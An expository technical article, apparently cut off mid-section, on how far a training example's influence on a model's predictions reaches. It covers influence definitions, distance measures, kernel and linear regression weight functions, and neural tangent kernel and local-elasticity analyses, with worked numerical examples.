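# How far a training example's influence on a model's predictions extends across input space

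## What it means for a training example to influence a prediction

The influence of a training example is the change in a model's predictions that comes from adding, removing, reweighting or relabelling that example. Data attribution methods score training examples by their influence on a chosen prediction or behaviour. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a simple case in which an image classifier's training set contains a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". The classifier fits this photograph during training and then outputs "chair" for it, which it would not do if the photograph had been left out. It is harder to tell which other photographs the classifier now gets wrong as a result. The errors might be limited to near-copies of that picture, or they might extend to every cat on a sofa.

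A training example is an input together with the output wanted for it, here a photograph and a label. A neural network turns the input into a prediction by arithmetic on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The loss measures how far the prediction falls from the label: it is small when the network gives the label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew, and a step moves each parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

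$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Here θ is the parameters, z is the example, L is the loss and η is the step size. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of update, but starts from an already trained model and usually runs on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

Training on one photograph affects predictions for others because the network uses the same parameters for every input. A training step that raises the score for "chair" on one photograph of a cat also shifts the outputs for other cats, dogs and lorries. Most of these shifts are negligible, but some are large, and some lower the score for "chair".

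Chance also plays a part in training. The starting parameters and the order of the examples differ from run to run, and some predictions differ with them. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, therefore define influence with probabilities. For a training example *i* and any input *x* with label *y*,

$$\text{infl}(i, x) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x) = y] \; - \; \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x) = y]$$

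The first term is the chance that a model *h*, trained by procedure *A* on the full dataset *S*, outputs *y* at *x*. The second is the same chance when the dataset lacks example *i*. If *x* is the training example itself, the difference is its self-influence, which Feldman and Zhang also call memorisation. For any other input, Triantafillou and colleagues use the term cross-influence. Mislabelled examples tend to have strong self-influence because, as *f-INE* (2025) explains, training on them is what lowers the loss on their own wrong labels. The effect at the cat photograph itself is therefore seldom in doubt, but the effect at other inputs is harder to determine.

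### Removal, addition, relabelling and further training

A training example's influence can mean the change in a model's predictions when the example is removed, added, relabelled, or used for one more training step. These measures can give very different results. If the fully memorised cat photograph is removed and the model is retrained, its prediction for the photograph changes from "chair" to something else. One more gradient step on the photograph changes almost nothing, because the loss and gradient on it are already near zero.

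A model with a single parameter shows how the other cases differ. The parameter is a "chair" score, which the model assigns equally to five photographs. Three are cats labeled 0, one is a chair labeled 1, and the fifth is the cat wrongly labeled 1. With squared error as the loss, the best score is the average of the labels, 0.40.

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Remove the mislabelled cat and retrain | 0.25 |
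| Correct its label to 0 and retrain | 0.20 |
| Leave it in, add a correctly labelled copy and retrain | 0.33 |
| Take one gradient step on it as it stands | 0.46 |
| Take one gradient step on it with the label corrected | 0.36 |

The steps have size 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error. Adding an example reverses the effect of removing it only when the rest of the data is the same. For instance, adding the mislabelled cat to the other four raises the score from 0.25 back to 0.40. A corrective example is a correctly labelled example added to fix an error, or an existing one relabelled or rewritten for that purpose. It has less effect if the error stays in the data.

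Relabelling goes further than removal in this model, and this should be expected more generally. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, treat changing an example as moving weight from the old version to the new one. Relabelling therefore adds a pull towards the new label as well as taking away the pull of the old one, which is all that removal does. The gap is wide in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. *Datamodels* (2022) reports searching for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes a network misclassify a given test image. For about half of the test images, an estimated 250 removals or fewer were enough. Mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images, instead of removing them, was enough for half of the test set.

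Language models show a similar split. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each fine-tuning example influenced whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They used these estimates to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four open-weight models. They deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses, retraining each time from the same starting model with the data in the same order. Deletion and doubling gave unstable results that were sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting made the models decline these questions more or less often, as intended.

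They repeated the experiment on one model with refusal of harmful requests as the target. On one benchmark, the unmodified model scored 0.792. Deleting the examples with the most positive influence estimates gave 0.784 and doubling their weight gave 0.779, whereas rewriting their responses as refusals gave 0.880 and rewriting them as compliance gave 0.334. Most of the drop to 0.334 probably didn't depend on which examples they chose, since rewriting a random selection as compliance gave 0.346. The CIFAR-10 and language-model results both concern groups of examples, and a single example will usually have a much smaller effect. Still, the effect of deleting an example is likely to be a misleading estimate of the effect of correcting it.

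Removal can also miss an example's influence when the model can learn the same thing from many other training examples, because taking one out leaves the prediction unchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes. A model retrained without two of its many circles still gets those circles right, but a model retrained without one of its few stars gets that star wrong. A removal effect of zero can therefore mean either that the model learned nothing from the example or that it could have learned the same thing from similar examples.

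The kind of influence one can measure also depends on access. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an example's contribution to producing the model from the finished model's sensitivity to that example. Measuring contribution requires retraining without the example (the leave-one-out effect). Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually cannot do that, but can still measure sensitivity. The paper proposes training the finished model further, once on all the data and once on all the data except the example, and comparing the results, averaged over several random orders. The run on all the data serves as a baseline because most networks stop training before they have fully settled, so further training changes their predictions even when no example is removed.

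### Four ways to measure distance

To say how far an influence extends, one needs a measure of distance between inputs, and the choice is far from innocent.

Raw input distance compares two images pixel by pixel. It takes little compute, but it agrees poorly with what people see. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but its pixels little. Raw input distance can also mislead about influence. Koh and Liang trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens and compared each training image's estimated influence on a test seven with its pixel overlap with that seven. Many training sevens made the classifier less confident that the test image was a seven, because it treated them as unlike that image, although overlap alone would predict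 that every training seven helps.

The usual alternative is distance in an embedding, the vector of internal activations a network uses to represent an input. The embedding is often taken from the layer just before the output, so the prediction is a linear function of it. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them on which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. Distances in the embeddings of trained networks matched those judgements far better than older formulas did. Untrained networks did much worse, so the match depends on training as well as architecture.

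An embedding can also miss visible differences between images, though. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images that are nearly identical in the embedding from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, but clearly different in the embedding from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. Pairs counted if their cosine similarity (which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way) was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The differences were plain ones, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered questions about them correctly 95.7% of the time. If two photographs have the same embedding and training adjusts only the final layer, every training step on one changes the output for both by the same amount, so training can't make the model give them different outputs.

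Embedding distances are also specific to one version of one model. Later fine-tuning methods, such as the one in *un²CLIP* (2025), improve CLIP on these pairs. Training on an example can shift the embedding too. When Feldman and Zhang froze a network's embedding and retrained only the last layer, their estimates identified none of the memorised examples, which suggests that most memorisation happens in the layers before it.

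Distance along the data is the length of a path between two inputs that follows the surface on which the data lie. If the inputs were points on a rolled-up sheet of paper, two points on neighbouring turns of the roll would be close in a straight line but far apart along the paper. In practice, one approximates the path by short hops from each data point to its nearest neighbours. For example, the first and last frames of a film of a cat turning round may differ in most of their pixels, but the frames in between connect them through a series of tiny changes.

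Finally, when people hope that a correction will "generalise", they usually have shared meaning in mind. No formula defines shared meaning, and it varies with the purpose. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and there is no single right answer. Embeddings capture meaning only in part. *CRCE* (2025) reports that in CLIP's embedding, "dog" is at a distance of 0.419 from "cat" but 0.539 from "guide dog". Those distances give no reason to expect that correcting an error about dogs will affect guide dogs before cats.

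### The influence-against-distance curve

A training example's influence on a single output, such as the probability of "chair", at an input *x* is that probability with the example in the training set minus the probability without it. One can plot this difference for many inputs against their distance from the example. The height of the curve at distance zero is the example's effect on the model's prediction for the example itself. The reach is how far out the influence stays appreciable, so it depends on both a threshold and the measure of distance.

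The oldest model for such a curve is a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs as a model treats them. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes kernel regression, in which the prediction at a point is a weighted average of the training labels. The kernel turns the distance to each training point, divided by a chosen width, into a weight between 0 and 1, with less weight for distant points. The justification is the hope that nearby points have similar labels. That hope fails when a point is mislabelled, but the kernel still gives the wrong label weight in nearby predictions.

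For a neural network, nobody chooses the curve in advance, and it need not fall smoothly. It can cross zero, as the harmful sevens suggest. Predictions for two inputs at the same distance can move in opposite directions, so the average at each distance can look flat while individual predictions change a good deal. A useful plot therefore shows the spread as well as the average. There are also usually far more distant inputs than nearby ones, so a slight influence on all the distant inputs may flip more predictions than a strong influence on a few nearby ones.

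Papers use different sign conventions for influence, which matters when comparing their results. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) gives an example a positive score if more weight on it raises the loss on a test input, so positive means harmful. In *RelatIF* (2020), positive means helpful. Under either convention, an example's sign can also change between test inputs, because an example that pushes every prediction toward "chair" is helpful on chairs and harmful on cats.

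People use influence in three main ways. One is to look for the source of an error. Jørgensen and colleagues took the fours and nines from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, relabelled 20% of the training nines as fours, and trained a small network on them. They estimated each training image's influence on the test images the network got wrong, using influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the network. Almost 90% of the roughly 1,190 relabelled images scored above a threshold of 0.5, as did 0.40% of the correctly labelled ones, or about forty images. This would help anyone checking labels by hand, though the experimenters had picked a network that label errors visibly harmed. On chest X-rays with a larger network, mislabelled images again tended to score higher.

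Knowing how far an example's influence extends also helps in judging whether a correction is worth adding to the training set. A correctly labelled cat photograph is worth adding if its influence extends to the other cats that the classifier mislabels as chairs and fades before it reaches real chairs. If its influence doesn't extend far enough, the classifier will label that photograph correctly but continue to mislabel the other cats.

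The third is to foresee side effects by looking at the part of the curve where nobody intended a change. When Luo and colleagues rewrote influential examples as refusals, the model's score on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that a model should answer, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting randomly chosen examples the same way left that score at 0.504, but it also barely changed the model's refusal of harmful requests.

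## Kernel and linear regression, where influence can be computed exactly

For a few simple models, a formula gives the whole curve of influence against distance exactly, without retraining. Each prediction in these models is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Changing one label by 1 therefore changes a prediction by that label's weight in it. The single "chair" score shared by five photographs is a trivial case. It is the average of the labels, so each label has weight 0.2 in every prediction and its influence curve is flat.

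### The weight function

Gaussian process regression is a more useful case. It treats the unknown function as a random one, and the kernel *k* gives the correlation between its values at two inputs. Each training label is the function's value plus random noise of variance σ². The prediction at a new input *x*\* is

$$f(x_*) = k(x_*)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

Here *y* is the list of training labels, *K* is the table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, *k*(*x*\*) is the list of kernel values between *x*\* and each training input, and *I* is the identity matrix. Sollich and Williams, in *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression*, group everything except the labels into one vector:

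$$h(x_*) = (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k(x_*), \qquad f(x_*) = \sum_i h_i(x_*)\, y_i$$

This vector is called the weight function, a name from Silverman's *Spline Smoothing* (1984). The influence curve of training example *i* consists of the values of *h*ᵢ at every possible input.

In kernel regression by simple averaging, the weights depend only on how close each training point is to *x*\*. With the matrix inverse, they also depend on how close the training points are to one another, so adding a correctly labelled point beside an example would change that example's weight.

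### A wrong label among three points

Suppose there are three training inputs, at −2, 0 and 2. The kernel is exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance between two inputs, and the noise variance is 0.1. The correct label is 0 everywhere, but the point at 0 has the label 1 by mistake. The kernel is 1 at distance zero, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.0003 at distance 4, so

$$K + 0.1 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.135 & 0.0003 \\ 0.135 & 1.1 & 0.135 \\ 0.0003 & 0.135 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

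Multiplying the labels by the inverse of this matrix gives the coefficients −0.115, 0.937 and −0.115. The prediction is then a sum of three bumps, one centred on each training input:

$$f(x) = 0.937\, e^{-x^2/2} - 0.115 \left( e^{-(x-2)^2/2} + e^{-(x+2)^2/2} \right)$$

The other two labels are 0 and contribute nothing to the weighted sum, so this prediction is also the wrong label's weight at *x*.

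| Input *x* | Bump at 0 | Bumps at −2 and 2 | Weight of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.937 | −0.031 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.827 | −0.042 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.569 | −0.071 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.304 | −0.102 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.127 | −0.115 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 0.041 | −0.102 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.010 | −0.070 | −0.06 |

If a prediction above 0.5 counts as class 1, the mistake flips the class of every input within a distance of almost 1.

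The negative weights arise because the model also fits the neighbouring labels. The bump at 0 alone would raise the prediction at 2 to 0.127, but the label there is 0, so the fit adds a small negative bump at 2 that cancels most of the rise. Beyond 2, the bump at 0 shrinks towards zero sooner than the negative one, so the wrong label lowers predictions. Simple averaging with the same kernel would give the wrong label a weight of 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 3, and never a negative weight.

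Correcting the label to 0 brings every prediction to 0. Removing the point does the same, but only because both neighbours have the label 0. To see what removal does in general, fit the model without example *i* and then add *i* back with whatever label the smaller model predicts for it. The example now agrees with the fit and changes nothing. The model trained on the real data differs from this one in a single label, so the difference between their predictions is that label's weight times the change in the label:

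$$f(x) - f_{-i}(x) = h_i(x)\,\big[y_i - f_{-i}(x_i)\big] = h_i(x)\,\frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{1 - h_i(x_i)}$$

Here *f*₋ᵢ is the model trained without example *i*. The last expression contains only quantities from the full model, so one fit gives the leave-one-out effect of every example.

The curve for removing an example therefore has the same shape as the curve for relabelling it, and only the height differs. For instance, if the neighbours at −2 and 2 had the label 1, they would predict 0.25 at 0 without the middle point. Removing the middle point, whose label is 1, would then move every prediction three quarters as far as changing its label to 0. Removing an example has no effect if the other examples already predict its label exactly, as with the redundant circles.

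### Influence that grows with distance

In linear regression, an example's influence can grow with distance. Take a straight line through the origin, fitted by least squares to points at inputs 1, 2 and 3. The sum of the squared inputs is 14, and the weight of the label at *x*ᵢ on the prediction at *x* is *x*ᵢ*x*/14. The label at 3 has weight 9/14, or 0.64, on the prediction at 3. Its weight on the prediction at 10 is 30/14, or 2.14, so an error of 1 in that label shifts the prediction at 10 by 2.14. The line's only adjustable number is its slope, and a change in slope shifts predictions more the further they are from the origin.

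Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, describe the general case. Let *X* be a table with one row per example and one column per coefficient. The fitted values are then

$$\hat{y} = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

The entry *h*ᵢⱼ is the influence of label *j* on the fitted value at example *i*. An example's leverage is its diagonal entry *h*ᵢᵢ, the weight of its label on its own fitted value. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and averages *p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of coefficients and *n* the number of examples. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any example whose leverage is more than twice the average.

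They use this to predict the strength of ten wooden beams from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.604. Neither of its two measurements is extreme, but their combination is unusual for this set of beams. Its label has a weight of −0.274 on the fitted strength of beam 1, which lies on the other side of the main group. Beam 1 has a lower leverage, 0.418, but removing it changes its own fitted strength by 0.319, while removing beam 4 changes beam 4's by 0.256. The change is larger for beam 1 because its measured strength is further from the fitted value, and the removal formula multiplies the weight by that gap.

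The *k*-nearest-neighbours method averages the labels of the *k* training points closest to the input. A label's weight drops abruptly from 1/*k* to 0 where *k* other training points are closer to the input. With *k* = 1 and training points at −2, 0 and 2, the label at 0 fully determines predictions between −1 and 1 and has no effect outside that range. With *k* = 2, the point at 0 is always one of the two nearest, so its label has weight 0.5 at every input, however distant.

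### What sets the width of the curve

The table below gives the weight of the label at 0 in the three-point example under four sets of assumptions about noise and smoothness. The length-scale ℓ stretches the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel from exp(−*d*²/2) to exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²). The exponential kernel, exp(−*d*), assumes a much rougher function than the Gaussian does.

| Assumptions | *x* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
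|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 1, noise variance 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| The same with noise variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| The same as the first row with ℓ = 2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.10 | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Exponential kernel, noise variance 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

More noise lowers the curve and shrinks its negative part. If we assume a smoother function (ℓ = 2), the wrong label has little effect at its neighbour but a large effect at 4, where no training point constrains the curve.

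With many examples it is easier to replace the separate training points by an even spread of ρ points per unit of input space. The weight function then becomes a single smooth curve, the equivalent kernel *h*(*r*), where *r* is the distance between the example and the prediction. One example's weight is about *h*(*r*)/ρ. The formula is simplest when one splits functions into waves of different frequencies *s*:

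$$\tilde{h}(s) = \frac{S(s)}{S(s) + \sigma^2/\rho}$$

Here *S*(*s*) is the strength of frequency *s* in the original kernel, and *h̃*(*s*) is the fraction of a wave's amplitude in the labels that remains in the predictions. The model preserves slow waves, for which *S*(*s*) is far above σ²/ρ, almost completely and smooths away fast waves as if they were noise. With more data or less noise, it also preserves faster waves, which requires a narrower influence curve. Data density and noise variance affect the curve only through the ratio σ²/ρ, so doubling the number of examples narrows it exactly as much as halving the noise variance does.

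How quickly the curve narrows depends on the kernel. For the exponential kernel exp(−α*r*) in one dimension, Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give an exact result:

$$h(r) = \frac{\alpha\rho}{\sigma^2\beta}\, e^{-\beta r}, \qquad \beta^2 = \alpha^2 + \frac{2\alpha\rho}{\sigma^2}$$

With α = 1, noise variance 1 and 100 examples per unit, an example's weight is about 0.07 at distance zero and falls to roughly a third of that at a distance of 0.07. With 10,000 examples per unit, the weight at distance zero is about 0.007, and it falls to roughly a third of that at a distance of about 0.007.

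The Gaussian kernel has no such exact formula, but Sollich and Williams derive an approximation that becomes exact as the density grows. The strength *S*(*s*) drops so steeply that one can treat every frequency below a cutoff *s*_c as passing and every frequency above it as blocked. In one dimension this gives

$$h(r) \approx \frac{\sin(2\pi s_c r)}{\pi r}, \qquad s_c^2 = \frac{1}{2\pi^2\ell^2}\,\log\frac{\rho\sqrt{2\pi\ell^2}}{\sigma^2}$$

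The density appears inside a logarithm, so adding data hardly narrows the curve. In the setting that Sollich and Williams plot (ℓ² = 0.004, noise variance 0.1), the formula gives a first zero at a distance of 0.062 for 100 points per unit and 0.045 for 10,000.

| Assumed smoothness | Width of the curve at high density ρ | Narrowing from 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential kernel (no derivatives) | proportional to ρ^(−1/2) | 10 times |
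| Matérn-3/2 kernel (one derivative) | proportional to ρ^(−1/4) | 3.2 times |
| Gaussian kernel (infinitely many derivatives) | proportional to 1/√(log ρ) | 1.4 times in the setting above |

Whether a dataset is dense depends on the kernel's length-scale, ℓ. Sollich and Williams, in *Understanding Gaussian Process Regression Using the Equivalent Kernel*, show that stretching the original kernel stretches the influence curve by the same factor, provided the number of examples per correlation volume does not change. The correlation volume is the region around a point where the kernel is above some threshold. In *D* dimensions it grows as ℓ to the power *D*, so a dataset that is dense along a line can be very sparse in hundreds of dimensions.

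Real data are also denser in some places than in others. Silverman worked this out for spline smoothing, which fits the curve that minimises the squared error plus λ times a measure of roughness. Away from the edges of the data, an example at *t* has an influence curve with a fixed shape *K*(*u*) and a width of

$$\lambda^{1/4} f(t)^{-1/4}, \qquad K(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-|u|/\sqrt{2}} \sin\!\left(\frac{|u|}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{\pi}{4}\right)$$

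where *f*(*t*) is the local density of training inputs and *u* is distance divided by the width. Where the inputs are 16 times as dense, the curve is half as wide. Averaging over a fixed number of neighbours would make it 16 times narrower. Silverman compared the approximation with exact weights for 100 unevenly spaced points and found the two almost indistinguishable in the middle of the data. They disagreed noticeably only for the very last point.

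The spline and Gaussian curves both dip below zero, which is useful even when every label is correct. An average with only positive weights flattens peaks, because the points around a peak are lower than the peak itself. Small negative weights on the outer, lower points counteract this flattening. The deepest dip is about 4% of the curve's maximum for the spline and 22% for the Gaussian approximation. The exact Gaussian curve ripples less because its frequency cutoff isn't perfectly sharp.

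The smooth curve is a good guide to how far a training example's influence extends, but a poor replacement for the exact weights. When Sollich and Williams used it to make predictions, their errors were clearly larger than with full Gaussian process regression, even though the curve looked very close to the weights. Unlike the curve, the exact weights adjust to the gaps and clusters in a particular dataset.

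### When distant examples still matter

Nearby examples can make distant ones irrelevant, as narrow curves suggest. Geostatisticians call this the screening effect, and *When does the screening effect hold?* (Stein, 2011) shows that it depends on the kernel and on where the nearby points lie. With the exponential kernel in one dimension and no noise, an observation behind a closer one adds no information. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel and a single observation very close to the target, adding one at distance 1 cuts the expected squared error by about 30%, because it helps to estimate the slope. Two observations close to the target supply the slope themselves, and the benefit of the distant one vanishes.

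The Gaussian kernel assumes a function so smooth that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. In *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, Karvonen and Oates (2026) place noise-free training points in one corner of a square, in a region that covers a sixteenth of its area. The Gaussian kernel gives almost no uncertainty even in parts of the square with no data, while with Matérn kernels uncertainty rises quickly outside the corner. They recommend a Matérn kernel with one or two derivatives as the default.

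The same smoothness makes the exact weights hard to compute. For 21 evenly spaced points on an interval half as long as the length-scale, inverting *K* without a noise term can magnify rounding errors by a factor of more than 10²⁴, far beyond what standard computer arithmetic can handle. Software usually adds a small noise variance to make the inversion possible, which changes the model slightly. Because the kernel imposes this smoothness, a long reach in a Gaussian-kernel model may come from the choice of kernel and not from anything in the data.

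### What carries over to neural networks

The leverage and removal formulas apply exactly to a network if its embedding stays frozen and training fits only a linear final layer by squared error, because this is linear regression with the embedding as input. Most classifiers train on a different loss, under which predictions are not a weighted sum of labels, and most training also changes the embedding.

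The whole network also behaves this way in a theoretical limit. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that a very wide network can fit its training data while its parameters barely move from their random starting values. Training is then equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at two inputs. Unlike practical networks, such a network learns no new features.

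Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, show that some infinitely wide networks that learn features still make kernel predictions, but with a kernel that depends on the training data. In their test on a two-layer network trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, this adapted kernel reproduced the network's predictions well only when training included weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero.

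Once the kernel depends on the labels, a label affects predictions in two ways. If the prediction is still a sum of weights times labels, the effect of a small change in label *j* is

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial y_j} = h_j(x) + \sum_i y_i\,\frac{\partial h_i(x)}{\partial y_j}$$

The term *h*ⱼ(*x*) is the influence curve computed from the finished network's kernel. The sum measures how label *j* affects the weights of all the training examples by changing the kernel, so it is zero when the kernel is fixed. When the kernel is learned, the formula does not require the sum to shrink with distance from example *j*, so a curve computed from the final kernel can miss distant effects.

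Learned features can extend a training example's influence, as a small convolutional network illustrates. Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, study a network that applies the same filters to *N* separate windows of an input, each *S* numbers long. The corresponding fixed kernel compares two inputs window by window, so a pattern in one window has zero similarity to the same pattern in another. Because the trained network shares its filters across windows, what it learns from one can change its output for the others. For a simple target, Naveh and Ringel expect the trained network to need on the order of *N* + *S* examples and the fixed kernel to need on the order of *N* × *S*.

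The kernel keeps changing for longer in some networks than in others. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel on ten training points while a vision transformer trained for 800 epochs (passes through the data). Most of the change came in the first 50 epochs, and the kernel looked almost constant after about 200. The learning rate also affects how the kernel changes; *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that larger rates align the kernel's main directions more closely with the labels.

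In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), a small network learned addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap round to 0 after 96. Its kernel kept developing a periodic pattern across the possible answers between training steps 3,000 and 20,000, although the network already fitted its training examples for much of that time. With a kernel like this, influence would probably rise and fall repeatedly as the answers get further apart, and an influence curve computed when training accuracy first levelled off would miss much of the pattern.

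## Training on one example and measuring which predictions move

When a network's kernel keeps changing during training, no simple formula gives an example's influence over the whole of training. It is much easier to measure the effect of one further step by training the network on a single example and recording which predictions change.

1. Save the model's parameters and the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.
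2. Choose probe inputs at a range of distances from the example: near-copies, others of its class, other classes, and some with no obvious connection. Record the model's output on each.
3. Take one gradient step on the example, or a few.
4. Record the outputs again and plot each change against the probe's distance.
5. Restore the saved parameters before testing another example.

Training on one example and measuring which predictions move takes almost no compute compared with retraining. Most of the probe inputs should be far from the training example, because a few near-copies will show that a change spreads but not where it stops.

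### The two gradients behind each change

Take a network with a single output *f*(*x*), such as a score for "chair". By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on an example (*x*, *y*) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, times the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. A small step on the example therefore changes the output at another input *x*′ by

$$f(x', \theta_{\text{new}}) - f(x', \theta) \approx -\eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x', \theta),\, \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta) \big\rangle$$

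If the loss is half the squared error, its slope is *f*(*x*) − *y*, and the change becomes

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\, [\,y - f(x)\,]\, K(x', x)$$

A small gradient step on one training example changes the prediction at another input by approximately the step size, times the error at the training example, times *K*, the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the parameters. *K* is the neural tangent kernel, computed here for an ordinary network at its current parameters. It is large when the same parameter changes would raise both outputs, and negative when raising one would lower the other.

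Only *K* depends on *x*′, so the label sets the height of the curve but not its shape. For the memorised cat photograph, the curve is flat at zero until the label is corrected to 0. The error is then about −1, so a step lowers the "chair" score wherever *K* is positive. Measuring how far a correction would spread therefore requires running the test with the corrected label.

In a linear model the gradient is the input, so *K* is the inner product of the two inputs. *K* grows as *x*′ moves further in the direction of *x*, as leverage does in linear regression.

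### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, proposed that neural networks behave differently. They call a network locally elastic if a training step on one input changes predictions at similar inputs much more than at dissimilar ones, with the effect fading gradually in between. They define two measures:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x, x') = \frac{|f(x', \theta_{\text{new}}) - f(x', \theta)|}{|f(x, \theta_{\text{new}}) - f(x, \theta)|}, \qquad S_{\text{ker}}(x, x') = \frac{f(x', \theta) - f(x', \theta_{\text{new}})}{\eta\, \partial L / \partial f}$$

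The relative similarity, *S*_rel, is the size of the change in the prediction at *x*′ as a fraction of the size of the change at *x*. The kernelised similarity, *S*_ker, divides out the step size and the slope of the loss, which leaves approximately the neural tangent kernel. *S*_ker is signed, whereas *S*_rel is the same whether the prediction at *x*′ rose or fell.

He and Su explain local elasticity with a two-layer network of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so only some neurons are active at any given input. A step on *x* changes the weights of the neurons active at *x*, and this affects the output at *x*′ only through neurons that are active there as well. If the first-layer weights start at random values and only they are trained, the signed change at *x*′ as a fraction of the change at *x* is approximately

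$$\frac{x \cdot x' + 1}{\|x\|^2 + 1} \times \frac{\text{number of neurons active at both } x \text{ and } x'}{\text{number of neurons active at } x}$$

For a linear network, only the first fraction applies. If both inputs have length 1 and the network is wide, the whole expression depends only on the angle between them:

| Angle between *x* and *x*′ | Linear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
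| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At random starting weights, the ReLU neurons narrow the curve only moderately and don't fully cancel the growth with distance. If *x*′ points the same way as *x* but is twice as long, the ratio is 1.5 for the linear network and 1.35 for the ReLU network, so the step changes the prediction at *x*′ more than the prediction at *x*. Scaling all inputs to a similar length avoids this.

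To test the idea, He and Su built two artificial datasets, one with points along curves coiled round a ring and one with points on the walls of folded boxes. During training, they recorded the relative similarity for pairs of points from the same class and measured its correlation with the distance between the points along the curves or walls. A correlation of −1 would mean the relative similarity falls in a straight line as distance grows.

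| Dataset | ReLU network | Linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Coiled curves | −0.97 | −0.48 |
| Folded boxes | −0.92 | −0.14 |

On the coiled curves, the average relative change was 0.44 for the ReLU network and 0.68 for the linear one. A network with smooth sigmoid neurons, which never switch off completely, had a correlation of −0.99 on the same data, so hard switching can't be the whole explanation.

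The evidence from photographs is similar but more limited. He and Su took a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and updated it on 50 tabby cats, one at a time. Predictions for 25 tiger cats changed significantly more than predictions for 25 warplanes. In one case, they measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ. It was 0.03 for a tiger cat and 0.002 for a warplane, although the warplane was closer to the tabby in raw pixels (a distance of 511, against 854 for the tiger cat).

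They also used the two similarities to sort images into classes without labels. With a convolutional network, the kernelised similarity separated handwritten fives from nines with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for standard clustering of the pixels. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a two-layer network never exceeded 63%, where guessing would give 50%. So a smooth decline in influence with distance is well established on simple shapes, but much less so on natural images.

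### How training changes the curve

A prediction that moves can get better or worse. To tell which, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, looked at the loss instead of the output. A small step of size ε on one example changes the loss on another by

$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\varepsilon\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

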